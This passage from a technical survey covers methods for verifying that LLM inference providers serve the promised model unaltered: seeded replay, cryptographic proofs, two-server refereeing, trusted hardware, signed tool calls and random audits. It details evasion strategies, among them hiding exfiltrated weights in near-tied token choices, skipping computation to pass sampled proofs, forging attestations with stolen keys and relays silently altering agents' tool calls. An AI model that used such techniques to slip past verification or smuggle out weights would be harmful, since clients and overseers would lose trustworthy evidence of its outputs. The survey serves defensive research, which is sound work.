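A dishonest provider can still change tokens that are nearly tied. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) estimated how much this freedom would help in a different attack, where someone who controls the inference server smuggles out the model's weights by encoding them in the word choices of its replies. The paper found that rounding left the next token undetermined at only about 2% of positions, usually with two options. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, its check cut the information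 an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of what was otherwise possible, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The estimate assumes that the verifier is trustworthy, that the attacker cannot alter the logs or send data out another way, and that replies are chosen for checking at random, so the attacker cannot predict which ones will be checked.

In a 400-token reply, 2% of the positions is eight. With two options at each, a provider could choose among roughly $2^8 = 256$ texts, a tiny fraction of what ordinary sampling could produce, and few of those texts would contain the change a tamperer wants. With the supplier probabilities above, A beats B by less than 0.05 in fewer than 1% of requests, so a tamperer who changed only such near-ties could rarely turn an A into a B. To do so more often, it would have to wait for a favourable seed or risk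 a larger mismatch.

A patient attacker may escape detection altogether. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues gave their attacker the seed and let it change only near-ties, the monitor raised the alarm in at most 1.7% of simulated runs on two of the four models, even after 250 replies. The prompt also affects how much freedom the attacker has left. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) found that prompts designed to produce unpredictable text reduced the 200-fold slowdown to between 60-fold and 118-fold.

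### What a replay requires

A verifier needs the model's weights, so for a closed model only the developer or someone it trusts can run the check. The verifier also needs the complete text the model processed, including any system prompt and hidden reasoning. Someone has to store that text and let the verifier read it, which may conflict with a promise of privacy. Prime Intellect, for example, kept no logs, so it could not have replayed what the intruder's model wrote.

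If the verifier uses the prompt the client sent and the text the client received, a replay can also reveal changes made by a relay, but it can't show whether the relay or the provider made them.

Token-DiFR also requires the provider to accept or disclose a seed for each request and to use sampling code that the verifier can reproduce. vLLM's sampling code is public, and Karvonen and colleagues say the core of such code is typically a few dozen lines. They recommend that providers of open-weight models adopt a common version. Speculative decoding complicates this, because the verifier must also know whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement for a rejected one or an extra token added at the end. Karvonen and colleagues outline a method for this case but have not tested it.

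Sampling at temperature 0 involves no random choice, so a client can replay replies from existing services without a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B this way, with about 500,000 output tokens from each. Groq's results were close to those of the 16-bit model and Silicon Flow's to those of an 8-bit version, consistent with what each advertised. Results from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from those of the original. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference.

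Such a test finds honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could run the promised model whenever a client sets the temperature to 0 and a cheaper one otherwise. To check normal traffic without a seed, a verifier can use the probability that the promised model assigns to each token. For changes such as quantization, this takes about five to ten times as many samples as Token-DiFR, and a provider can manipulate the average, as described earlier.

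## Cryptographic proofs and disputes between servers

Few clients have the hardware to replay a large model's outputs, and clients of a closed model don't have its weights. With a cryptographic proof, the provider does the extra work instead. It sends a file with its reply, and the client checks the file on an ordinary computer without running the model. Because such proofs take a lot of computation to produce, researchers have also designed schemes that check only part of the computation or have two servers challenge each other's results.

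### Checking a product without repeating it

Most of an LLM's work is matrix multiplication, which is much easier to check than to do. Suppose a client asks a server to multiply two matrices, $A$ and $B$, and the server returns the matrix on the right, $C$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The 51 should be 50. Freivalds' algorithm, which dates from the 1970s, exposes the error without computing $AB$. The client picks a random row of numbers, say $r=(2,5)$, and multiplies both sides by it:

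$$(rA)B=(17,24)B=(253,294), \qquad rC=(253,299)$$

The results differ, so the client rejects the answer.

The check saves no work on matrices this small, but with 4,096 rows and columns, the usual method takes 69 billion multiplications and the check takes 50 million. In the small example, the check would have missed the error only if the second number in $r$ had been zero. In practice, the client draws the numbers in $r$ from 0 to $p-1$, where $p$ is a large prime, and keeps only remainders after division by $p$. Any wrong answer then passes with probability at most $1/p$, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime.

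The server must not know $r$ before it answers. If it knew that $r$ was $(2,5)$, it could return 27 instead of 22 and 48 instead of 50. The errors would cancel, because $2\times27+5\times48$ and $2\times22+5\times50$ both equal 294.

Generating a token for one client mostly means multiplying large matrices by single lists of numbers. Freivalds' check doesn't help here, because multiplying $r$ by the matrix takes as long as the original multiplication. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi et al., 2026) avoids this problem by encoding each weight matrix once in advance with an error-correcting code. The code spreads any single mistake over many positions, so the client can detect it by checking a few positions at random. The server computes the matrix products, and the client's own computer does the remaining, cheaper steps.

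With this method, a laptop without a separate GPU generated 7 to 15 verified tokens per second from Llama 4, a model with 400 billion parameters that it could not have run alone. The server did almost no extra work. Because the client checks the products behind every token, even one altered answer would fail the check. However, the weights must be public, and the server must run a whole-number version of the model, which did 0.2% worse than the original on a standard measure of text prediction. The tests also used a fast connection of one gigabit per second.

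### From one product to a whole model

For a closed model, the provider needs to convince the client without showing it any weights. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines zero-knowledge proofs as methods that let one party prove a statement to another without revealing anything further. Here the statement is that a particular set of weights, given this prompt, produces this reply. Designs vary, but the process is roughly as follows:

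1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, once per model.
2. It rewrites the model as arithmetic on whole numbers modulo a prime. Multiplication and addition carry over directly. Functions such as exponentials do not, so the provider replaces them with tables of precomputed values, which have 65,536 entries each in NanoZK.
3. It runs the model on the prompt and commits to all the intermediate numbers.
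4. It hashes these commitments to get random challenges. Since the hash depends on the numbers already fixed, the provider cannot arrange for errors to cancel as in the example above. The challenges combine millions of equations into a few, which will almost certainly fail if any of the original equations is false.
5. It answers the challenges, adding random masks so that the answers reveal nothing about the weights. These answers are the proof.

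The client checks the proofs against the published commitment, the prompt and the reply. For a 32-layer model, Wang puts the chance that a false proof passes at about 3 in $10^{37}$.

A full proof verifies every token it covers, as long as the statement includes the sampling rule and a seed that the provider could not choose after reading the prompt. If someone changes one digit of an account number, at least one equation becomes false, so nobody can make a valid proof for the altered reply. This holds whether or not the change saved computing, and whether a provider, an intruder or a relay made it.

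The client still has to know which model the commitment represents. If the model is open-weight, anyone can check the commitment against the public file. If it is closed, an outside evaluator could test the model behind the commitment, and clients could confirm that the same model was answering them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also suggests using proofs for internal security, since they would expose an attacker who tampered with the company's own token stream.

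Song objects that these systems prove the output of a whole-number approximation of the model, whereas real servers use floating-point arithmetic. The two versions can pick different tokens in long texts or when the top candidates are nearly tied, and an honest provider then cannot prove the reply it sent. A failed proof would look suspicious, and the pattern of failures over many requests could leak information about the hidden computation. A provider could avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number version to everyone, but it would have to change its production software.

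### What proving costs

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. *Sable* (2026) converts this time to 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token, which implies that the text was about 2,000 tokens long.

Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, extended proofs to every generated token of a reply. They criticise earlier work for covering only a single token or isolated parts of the model. Their system proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and 86 per minute for Google's Gemma 3, so proving a 400-token reply would take between two and five minutes. Checking the proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Splitting the proving among many machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens per minute.

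Wang's NanoZK proves each layer separately and links the proofs with hashes, so different machines can prove different layers. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers per token, where each layer took 94 seconds on an ordinary processor. For GPT-2, which is six times as wide, Wang projects 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, or about 14 minutes for all 12 layers in sequence and two minutes on 12 GPUs. An auditor could save time by checking only the layers that most affect the output, but the full guarantee requires checking every layer, and a provider who can guess which layers the auditor will check can cheat in the others.

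The largest model so far is the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. A team from Anthropic and several universities and companies used it to test FlashProve, which was released in November 2026. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, and the work of proving grows with that smaller number. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens per second. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 20 seconds to check. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and the commitment can then be used for roughly 16 million requests.

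The rate of 110 tokens per second includes prompt tokens, and the GPU reaches it only when it handles many requests together. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that proving a batch of 24 requests takes 221 to 226 seconds, with each request limited to 1,024 tokens of prompt and reply combined. A 1,024-token request proved alone takes about 59 seconds, at 17.41 tokens per second.

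FlashProve takes about 0.56 picoseconds of proving time per active parameter per token. Sable, which does not hide the weights, takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both are at least 40 times faster than zkLLM by this measure, though faster GPUs account for part of the gain. Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois considers real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years, according to a talk summary in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

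Proving is still far more expensive than inference. Pogorelec puts FlashProve's GPU cost at about 72 times that of running the model, rising to 94 times under the heaviest load tested. As Song notes, the comparison is with prefill, the fast parallel pass, so the ratio to ordinary token-by-token generation should be lower. For the provider in the earlier example, which spends $10,000 on a million replies, proving all of them could cost more than $700,000, while proving one would cost less than a dollar.

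Clients probably wouldn't pay 72 times the price for routine traffic, but many might pay a dollar and wait a minute for a proof before sending a large payment or running a command on a company's servers. They could read the reply before asking for a proof, so they would pay to prove only the replies that matter. The 1,024-token limit currently rules out most coding agents, whose prompts are much longer.

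Clients also have to trust the program that checks the proofs, because a mistake in it could let a false proof through. The FlashProve team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that its protocol rejects false statements. However, Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code that runs match exactly.

### Proving a random sample

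Song's FlashProve-Next tries to avoid both imitating the model's arithmetic in whole numbers and proving every step. The provider serves replies with its normal software, which records intermediate results as it runs. The provider then commits to this record, and random numbers select blocks of computation and individual token choices. The provider proves in zero knowledge that each selected block is correct to within the rounding error its arithmetic allows.

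If a share $\sigma$ of the computation is wrong, $k$ random samples all miss it with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$. If half is wrong, ten samples all miss it about once in 1,000 attempts. Song requires many more samples because a dishonest provider can discard an unfavourable proof and try again with new random values. Its default of 105 samples keeps the overall chance of successful cheating below $2^{-40}$, even if the provider makes $2^{64}$ attempts.

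The provider has to draw that many from each of three pools: computation on the prompt, computation on the generated tokens, and the choice of tokens. With a single pool, cheating in the reply would be hard to detect when the prompt is long. For example, with a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, generation is only about 5% of the work, so a provider could write the entire reply with a cheap model and still get 95% of the computation right.

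A stricter threshold needs more samples:

| Share of errors at which the guarantee starts | Samples in all three pools | Approximate proving cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (default) | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

By default, FlashProve-Next allows errors in just under half of the computation in a pool, or the substitution of just under half of the generated tokens, in every reply. Song chose this threshold to catch providers that cheat to save money. Using a cheaper model makes nearly every block wrong. Quantizing all the matrix products put 68% of the computation outside the tolerance, or 100% when errors in connected steps were also counted. A provider that stayed just below the threshold could save at most half the cost.

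Providers could still skip some computation without being detected. Song estimates that a provider could erase the model's intermediate results for the prompt above an early layer and save about 70% of the work of processing it, while only about 4% of the computation would count as wrong. Song excludes this attack as exotic because its only purpose would be to fool the proof system, but providers would have a reason to try it if clients came to rely on these proofs. With prompts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, a provider could also save between a fifth and a half of the computation by ignoring earlier tokens that barely affect the result, since the resulting errors are no larger than rounding errors.

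As Song acknowledges, the scheme offers little protection against a tamperer who changes only a few tokens. One altered token in a 400-token reply is 0.25% of the tokens, far below even the strictest threshold in the table. If each token is equally likely to be sampled, 105 samples have about a 23% chance of including the altered one, and if they do, the provider can discard the proof and draw again. Catching such a change reliably would require the provider to prove every token choice and the computation behind it, which amounts to a full proof.

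Proofs that use sampling also still take a lot of computation. For Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, one proof with 153 samples took 450.2 seconds of GPU time. It used a weaker mode, in which someone other than the provider supplies the randomness and the permitted chance of failure is about one in a million. FlashProve took about 59 seconds for a full proof of a request to a model with 17 billion active parameters, although the two tests used different GPUs and prove different things.

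### Committing to internal states

A provider can also reveal a few of the numbers it computed instead of producing a zero-knowledge proof. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to all of a model's activations in a Merkle tree. To build the tree, the provider hashes the values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. It can then reveal any value and show that it belongs to the tree by sending one extra hash per level, or about 30 for a billion values.

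The client picks a random number from the model's output and asks for the activations that feed into it. It then checks that

$$a_j=\phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}a_i\Big)$$

where $a_j$ is the number it picked, the $a_i$ are the activations that feed into it, the $w_{ij}$ are the promised model's weights and $\phi$ is a fixed function. Next it picks one of the $a_i$ at random and checks that in the same way, and so on back to the prompt. Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking isolated activations, but in their experiments the differences between models appeared mostly in late layers, so a check in an early layer would often pass. A complete path connects the output to a prompt that the client already knows.

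Making the commitment and revealing the values take milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof. In tests on Llama-2-7B and an image classifier, the check exposed every model that behaved very differently from the promised one. The protocol reveals some weights and activations, so it does not suit a provider that wants to keep its model secret.

The protocol's formal guarantee covers only the use of a substantially different model. The researchers also tried to forge records for wrong outputs, for example by swapping logits. All of these attempts failed, but that is weaker evidence than a proof that no attack can work. Like the fingerprints described earlier, the protocol would accept an altered text if the provider ran the promised model over it afterwards, unless the client also checked the choice of tokens.

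*TensorCommitments* proposes a similar scheme in which the provider encodes the activations as polynomials with several variables. The encoding follows the arrangement of the model's data by layer and position, which makes it faster to compute. On LLaMA2, the scheme added 0.97% to the provider's computing time, and the client's checks took 0.12% of the inference time and needed no GPU. The client chooses which layers to check, concentrating on those that most affect the output.

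The scheme depends on public parameters that someone must generate from a secret number. Anyone who kept that number could forge the provider's answers, so the client must trust whoever ran the setup. The cryptography guarantees only that a revealed value is the one the provider committed to, not that the promised model produced it, as the paper acknowledges. The chance of catching a wrong output depends on which layers the client checks, so a single altered answer may pass.

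### Two servers and a referee

A client that can use two servers needs much less cryptography. In refereed delegation, both servers run the same request, and the client assumes that at least one of them is honest. If the replies match, the client accepts them. If they differ, a referee finds out which server is wrong without repeating the whole computation.

Suppose the computation has a million steps, and each server has kept a hash of its state after every step. The servers agree on the starting point but disagree on the result. The referee asks both for the hash after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the servers first diverged in the second half; otherwise, they first diverged in the first half. Each question halves the range, so after about 20 questions the referee has found a single step where the servers agree on the input but disagree on the output. The referee then runs that step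 itself and rejects the server that got it wrong.

Verde, a 2025 system, applies refereed delegation to machine learning, and Anchuri and colleagues outline their own version. They note that Arbitrum and Optimism, two services that process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, already use the same procedure to settle disputes.

The client pays for two runs of the model instead of one, and the referee does almost no work unless the servers disagree. This takes more computation than replay, which needs only a parallel pass, but less than a full proof. A single changed token is enough to start a dispute, so the scheme catches even one altered answer if the other server handled the same request honestly. Requests that the client sends to only one server don't have this protection.

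Ordinary rounding differences would also cause disputes. Both servers therefore need to use the same random seed and run software that produces bit-identical results, even on different GPUs. Few inference services offer that today.

The assumption that one server is honest can fail even if the servers don't collude. Two relays with different names may buy from the same supplier, as the three shadow APIs described earlier may have done. An intruder may also exploit the same flaw in both servers' software. With a closed model, only the developer or a company it licenses can run a second server, so the client may not find an independent one.

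*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) allows both servers to be dishonest, as long as they do not collude. Under that condition, the client can detect even a single altered answer. The client checks the result itself, using information the model's owner publishes with the weights, so it needs no referee. Each server does no more work than ordinary inference requires. To use Llama 2-70B, the client stores 179 megabytes instead of the 140 gigabytes it would need to run the model locally.

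Neither server learns anything about the client's request. A common way to do this is to split each number at random into two parts. To multiply 7 by a weight of 3, for example, a client could send 52 to one server and −45 to the other. The servers return 156 and −135, which add up to 21, and neither can work out the 7 from the part it received.

Merbaum and colleagues can also hide the prompt using only one server, but the client must then exchange messages with the server for every matrix product. They consider this practical only over very fast links, such as those inside a data center.

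Hiding the request from the server makes selective tampering harder, because the server cannot single out requests that mention a bank transfer or a particular supplier. It could still single out a client by its account or network address, but it would have to alter the numbers without knowing how the change would affect the answer.

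## Trusted hardware and signed responses

A client can check where a reply came from using a digital signature, which takes far less computation than replaying or proving the provider's work and can cover every reply. A signature is a short value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if the message changes. A processor can sign a statement of which program it is running, or the provider can sign the reply itself so that the client can detect changes made on the way.

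### From measured code to a certificate

Server processors from Intel and AMD can run software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of memory that the processor encrypts and isolates. Even an administrator who controls the server's operating system cannot read or change its contents. Current versions protect a whole virtual machine. NVIDIA's GPUs have a similar mode, but *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that this mode works only with a TEE on the server's processor.

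An attestation is a certificate, signed by the hardware, that states which code is running. Details vary, but a careful check goes roughly like this:

1. The provider publishes the source code of its inference software, in a form that always builds into exactly the same file. Anyone can then build it and compute its hash.
2. When the protected machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. This hash is called the measurement. The software can contain the expected hash of the model's weights and refuse to load any other file.
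3. The client sends a random number. The processor signs an attestation containing that number, the measurement, the firmware's security level and the public key of the machine's encrypted channel. The chip maker vouches for the signing key.
4. The GPU signs its own report. According to *PAL*M* (2026), this covers its firmware and whether its protected mode is on.
5. The client checks the signatures, confirms that debugging is off and compares the measurement with the published one. Only then does it send the prompt, encrypted so that only the protected machine can read it.

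The random number stops the provider from reusing an old attestation, and the public key stops it from showing one machine's attestation while sending the prompt to another.

A provider could still build a special version of the software for one client and give that client the matching hash. A transparency log makes this hard to hide. It is a public list that its keeper can extend but cannot rewrite without detection. A client can use hash trees like those described earlier to check that the list contains a given version and that today's list extends yesterday's. If clients accept only logged versions, anyone can find and inspect the version a particular client received. The log doesn't show that a version is safe, so somebody still has to read the code.

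If the code is sound and the hardware works as intended, an attestation covers every token of every reply, including the random sampling. The client doesn't have to allow for rounding errors, and the provider can keep its weights secret. An administrator can't keep rerunning the model until it recommends a favoured supplier, because the replies can't be read outside the protected machine.

Xie and colleagues point out that attestation proves which code is running, but not that the code is harmless. The client also has to trust the chip maker to protect its keys, the firmware to be free of serious flaws, and whoever houses the machine to keep attackers away from it.

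### What the protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the slowdown by running the same models on the same server with confidential computing on and off. With well-configured software, turning it on reduced throughput by about 1% to 3%. The reduction was about 1.5% for a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs. Standard inference software without the right settings lost 30% to 40%.

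Calculations inside the GPU run at full speed. Encrypting the traffic between chips causes the delay, raising the time for each instruction the processor sends to the GPU from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a simulated generation step with 181 such instructions, sending them separately made the protected machine 2.4 times slower. Bundling them into one submission reduced the slowdown to 4%. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, did not measure the time for attestation or start-up. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) cites a comparable overhead of 4% to 8% for NVIDIA's older H100.

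For the provider that spends $10,000 on a million replies, an overhead of 1% to 3% would add $100 to $300, compared with more than $700,000 for full cryptographic proofs.

Jin and colleagues consider it impractical to run an entire large model inside a TEE, mainly because protected memory is limited. Asad and Grunseid's results weaken that objection for recent NVIDIA servers, but many other AI chips have no such protection. For these chips, Jin and colleagues propose that the provider run the model normally and commit to intermediate results. The client later picks parts of the calculation, and a TEE on an ordinary processor recomputes them without revealing the weights. Because this checks only a sample of the calculation, it can miss a rare alteration.

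### Physical attacks

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could steal the keys on which attestation depends. The most far-reaching attack, TEE.fail, became public in October. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that the equipment for it cost under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such attacks at about $170,000. They took an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, and could then use the key to sign false attestations on any computer.

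*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged attestation that contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. The attack also let Chuang and colleagues pass the GPU check while running an LLM application with no protection, by presenting a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They also extracted secret keys from protected machines with recent AMD processors.

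A provider with a stolen key could therefore serve most clients from protected machines and send a chosen client's requests to an unprotected one, where it could change the replies and the client's checks would all still succeed.

In its announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says its technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this type. Chuang and colleagues say Intel has indicated that a software update to the processor cannot fix the underlying weakness. Intel can revoke a stolen key once it learns of the theft. It did so in response to an automated program the researchers had built to produce fake attestations, but warned that a client using an old copy of the revocation list would still accept them. Intel is less likely to discover a theft if the thief uses the key against only a few clients.

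Clients can instead check who houses the machine. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that ordinary attestation does not show this. In Sakurai's design, an organisation such as a cloud company signs a list of its processors' unique identifiers. The client checks that the identifier in the attestation is on the list, which adds about five milliseconds. A key stolen from a machine elsewhere would carry an identifier that is not on the list. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD has one for registered cloud companies.

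These schemes require the client to trust the organisation's physical security. They help when a provider rents protected machines from a separate cloud company, since the provider's own staff cannot reach the hardware. When a provider runs its own data centres, no outside company keeps its staff away from the hardware.

Some attacks also work through software. *πCreds* (2026) cites one that gave the host's software read and write access to memory protected by Intel's system, which is enough to alter a reply.

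### Private inference in practice

Several companies already sell inference in TEEs under the name private inference, usually to promise privacy. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reviewed the field after a series of break-ins that November. In the failures it describes, attackers got in through software flaws and settings that the hardware could not correct, not through stolen attestation keys.

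Security researcher HD Moore exposed one case by planting fake secrets in prompts to many providers and watching for anyone using them. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company dropped three providers after investigating his findings. According to Miller, one of them was apparently Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference. The breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attacker also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE.

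At NEAR AI, an attacker ran code inside the protected machine. The company served its models with SGLang and had not password-protected some of its administrative functions. A second flaw, in NEAR AI's own software, let outside requests reach those functions. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the attacker could have read requests on the affected server, including confidential ones. The report mentions no altered replies, but the attacker could presumably have changed replies too. The attestation would probably have looked normal throughout, because it records the software loaded at launch and the attacker exploited a flaw in that approved software.

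Public files showed that the password was missing. Teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had reviewed dozens of versions of NEAR AI's software since July and flagged the problem in August, but it missed both flaws that the attacker combined. Public code lets outsiders look for such problems, but they may not find them before an attacker does.

A third problem affected Venice, which resells private inference from other companies. The key used to encrypt the answer travelled in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrote every time. An insider could have substituted their own key and read the answers. They could then have altered an answer and encrypted it with the client's key, unless the protected machine also signed its replies. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had missed the flaw.

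An auditor therefore has to look for anything the host can change without altering the measurement, such as a setting it supplies at start-up or a key it passes along. Miller knows of no bug bounty for this software and only one professional audit, a 2025 review of a component that all three services use.

Developers of closed models are also moving toward private inference. Miller reports that OpenAI was testing it in November 2026. According to Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, the Canadian developer Cohere plans to publish the full serving software behind its protected service so that outside auditors can check it. Without published code, a client would learn from an attestation only that the software had not changed since the last check.

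### Signing what an agent will execute

A signature can protect a reply from a relay without any special hardware. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first tests how well a relay can hide its changes. An experimental relay altered single edits in bug fixes for Django, a widely used web framework. The altered code failed a hidden security test in 69% of cases, compared with 10.5% for honest replies, but passed the ordinary tests almost as often as honest replies did. The best code-examining detector caught 9% of these changes, and 30% of those in a larger set of programming problems.

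The sign-c defence checks where a tool call came from instead of whether it looks suspicious. A program at the provider signs the tool calls, and a small program on the client's computer checks the signature before the agent acts.

Signing the raw bytes of a reply would cause false alarms, because honest relays often reformat them. One relay might write a payment as "to: A, amount: 50" and another as "amount: 50, to: A". sign-c first converts the tool calls to a canonical form, a standard layout that is the same for both versions. It contains each call's identifier, name and arguments, the order of the calls, and the reason the model stopped. Changing the amount to 5,000 changes the canonical form, but reordering the fields or adding spaces does not. The provider signs

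$$b=\langle s,\;t,\;H(\kappa(q)),\;H(\kappa(c))\rangle$$

where $s$ is the session, $t$ the turn in the conversation, $q$ the request, $c$ the tool calls, $\kappa$ the conversion to canonical form and $H$ a hash function. The session and turn numbers stop a relay from reusing an old signed payment. The hash of the request stops it from attaching a signed answer to a different question.

A relay could delete the signature so that the reply appears to come from a provider that doesn't sign. To prevent this, the client's program stores in advance which services sign their replies and with which key, and it rejects any reply from those services that lacks a valid signature. The client must get this information directly from the provider or with the program itself, since a relay that supplied the key could substitute its own. The relay can still withhold a reply, but the client will notice.

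In tests, sign-c rejected every altered tool call. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167%, to replies that took about 17.8 seconds. None of 694 honest replies failed the check, a result consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 0.4%. The tests covered reordered fields and changed spacing, but not relays that reassemble a streamed reply or translate between providers' formats, which could cause more false alarms.

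sign-c does not protect ordinary prose. A relay could replace supplier A with supplier B in a written recommendation without affecting the signature. Luo and colleagues left prose out because signing it led to the rejection of every reformatted reply. The scheme also needs the provider's cooperation.

### Putting the relay in trusted hardware

Xie and colleagues' design, AEGIS, requires no changes by the provider. The part of the relay that handles prompts and replies runs inside a TEE and forwards them unchanged. The client checks the TEE's attestation before sending anything. Accounts and billing stay outside the TEE, where the operator can see the length and timing of messages but not their content. The software in the TEE also has a fixed list of providers, so the operator cannot redirect a request to a server it chooses.

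The protected part has only 851 lines of code, which makes it much easier to review than a full inference server. In a test with ten flaws planted in this code, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten. The relay itself adds about six milliseconds per request. The prototype runs on Amazon's cloud, so the relay's operator has no physical access to the machine.

AEGIS protects prose as well as tool calls, and each piece of a streamed reply as it arrives. But it covers only one relay. If a request passes through several, each needs the same protection, and Xie and colleagues leave such chains to future work. A sign-c signature can pass through any number of relays, provided they change only the formatting.

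### Four possible tamperers

| Tamperer | Attested inference | sign-c | Attested relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay operator | Stops changes if the client encrypts directly to the protected machine | Stops changes to tool calls | Stops changes to the whole reply |
| Intruder at the provider | Stops changes unless the intruder gets inside the protected machine | Stops only changes made after signing | No protection |
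| Employee of the provider | Stops changes unless clients accept a harmful update | Stops only changes made after signing | No protection |
| Provider itself | Works only if outsiders guard the machine and review the code | No protection | No protection |

If an intruder swaps the model before the signing step, as at Prime Intellect, the substitute's tool calls would still get valid signatures. Attested software that checks the weights' hash would block the substitute from loading at start-up, but it might not detect weights replaced in a running server's memory.

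Attestation could also have exposed employees' unauthorised changes to a system prompt, like those at xAI, if the measurement had covered the prompt. Clients would have seen a new measurement and could have refused it until someone had reviewed the change. But providers update their software often, and a client that automatically accepts each new version has no protection against an employee who can publish one.

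The provider is the hardest attacker to defend against. If it owns the data centre, it has physical access to the hardware, and the $1,000 of equipment needed for an attack costs little compared with what a diverted payment could bring in. A client that wants protection from the provider therefore needs a separate company to house the machine and independent reviewers to check the code.

A provider can sign a false answer, so a signature proves only that the answer came from the provider. That still helps the client, because neither the provider nor a relay can easily blame the other for a signed tool call. If a later replay shows that the promised model would not have produced the call, the client can use the signed record as evidence against the provider.

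## Random audits and the chance of catching rare tampering

A client that cannot rely on the provider's hardware has to regenerate replies or ask for proofs, and checking every reply this way may take too much computation. The client can check a random sample instead, but its chance of finding tampering then depends mostly on how many replies the provider altered.

### From one altered output to a thousand

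The audit rate $c$ is the probability that the client checks any given output. A provider that alters one output escapes with probability $1-c$. If it alters $k$ outputs and the client decides separately whether to check each one, the provider escapes only if the client skips all $k$. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-c)^k$$

The table assumes that the check always recognises an altered output.

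| Audit rate $c$ | 1 altered | 10 altered | 100 altered | 1,000 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At an audit rate of 1%, the chance reaches 99% only when the provider has altered 459 outputs.

The two hypothetical providers described earlier are at opposite ends of this range. One substitutes a cheaper model in 300,000 of a million replies, so auditing 13 random replies has a 99% chance of catching at least one substitute. The other alters ten replies in a million, so auditing 10,000 at random has a 9.6% chance of catching at least one of them. Raising that chance to 99% would require auditing about 369,000.

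Random sampling has long worked well against cheating that saves money. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) used it to check that a storage company still had a client's files, by making the server prove it held randomly chosen blocks. A company that deletes data to free up space has to delete a lot of it, much as a provider that cuts computing costs has to cheat often, so a random sample is likely to catch either one.

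### Sampling parts of a computation

The same reasoning applies when an auditor checks parts of a computation instead of whole replies. AFTune, the system in which Jin and colleagues use a TEE to recompute selected parts, divides the work into $N$ blocks. If the provider alters $k$ of them and the client checks $m$, the chance of catching it is

$$P = 1-\frac{\binom{N-k}{m}}{\binom{N}{m}}$$

where the fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no altered block. With 1,000 blocks, 100 of them altered, a sample of ten has about a 65% chance of catching the provider.

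Jin and colleagues calculated the detection rates for several attacks on fine-tuning, in which a provider trains an existing model further on a client's data. These are for Llama-3.1-8B and 2,048 training examples:

| Attack | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skip half of the training steps | 5% of all blocks | 99.3% |
| Replace 10% of the training data | 20% of all blocks | 35.9% |
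| Replace 10% of the training data | 10% of the blocks that read the data | 97.8% |
| Change 10% of the model's parameters | 50% of all blocks | 50.0% |

Checking only the blocks that read the training data worked much better than checking twice the share of all blocks, because replaced data must appear in the blocks that read it. The parameter change in the last row can fit into a single block, so the chance of detecting it is no higher than the share of blocks checked. With blocks half the size, the same change touched two blocks, and the chance of detecting it rose to 74.9%.

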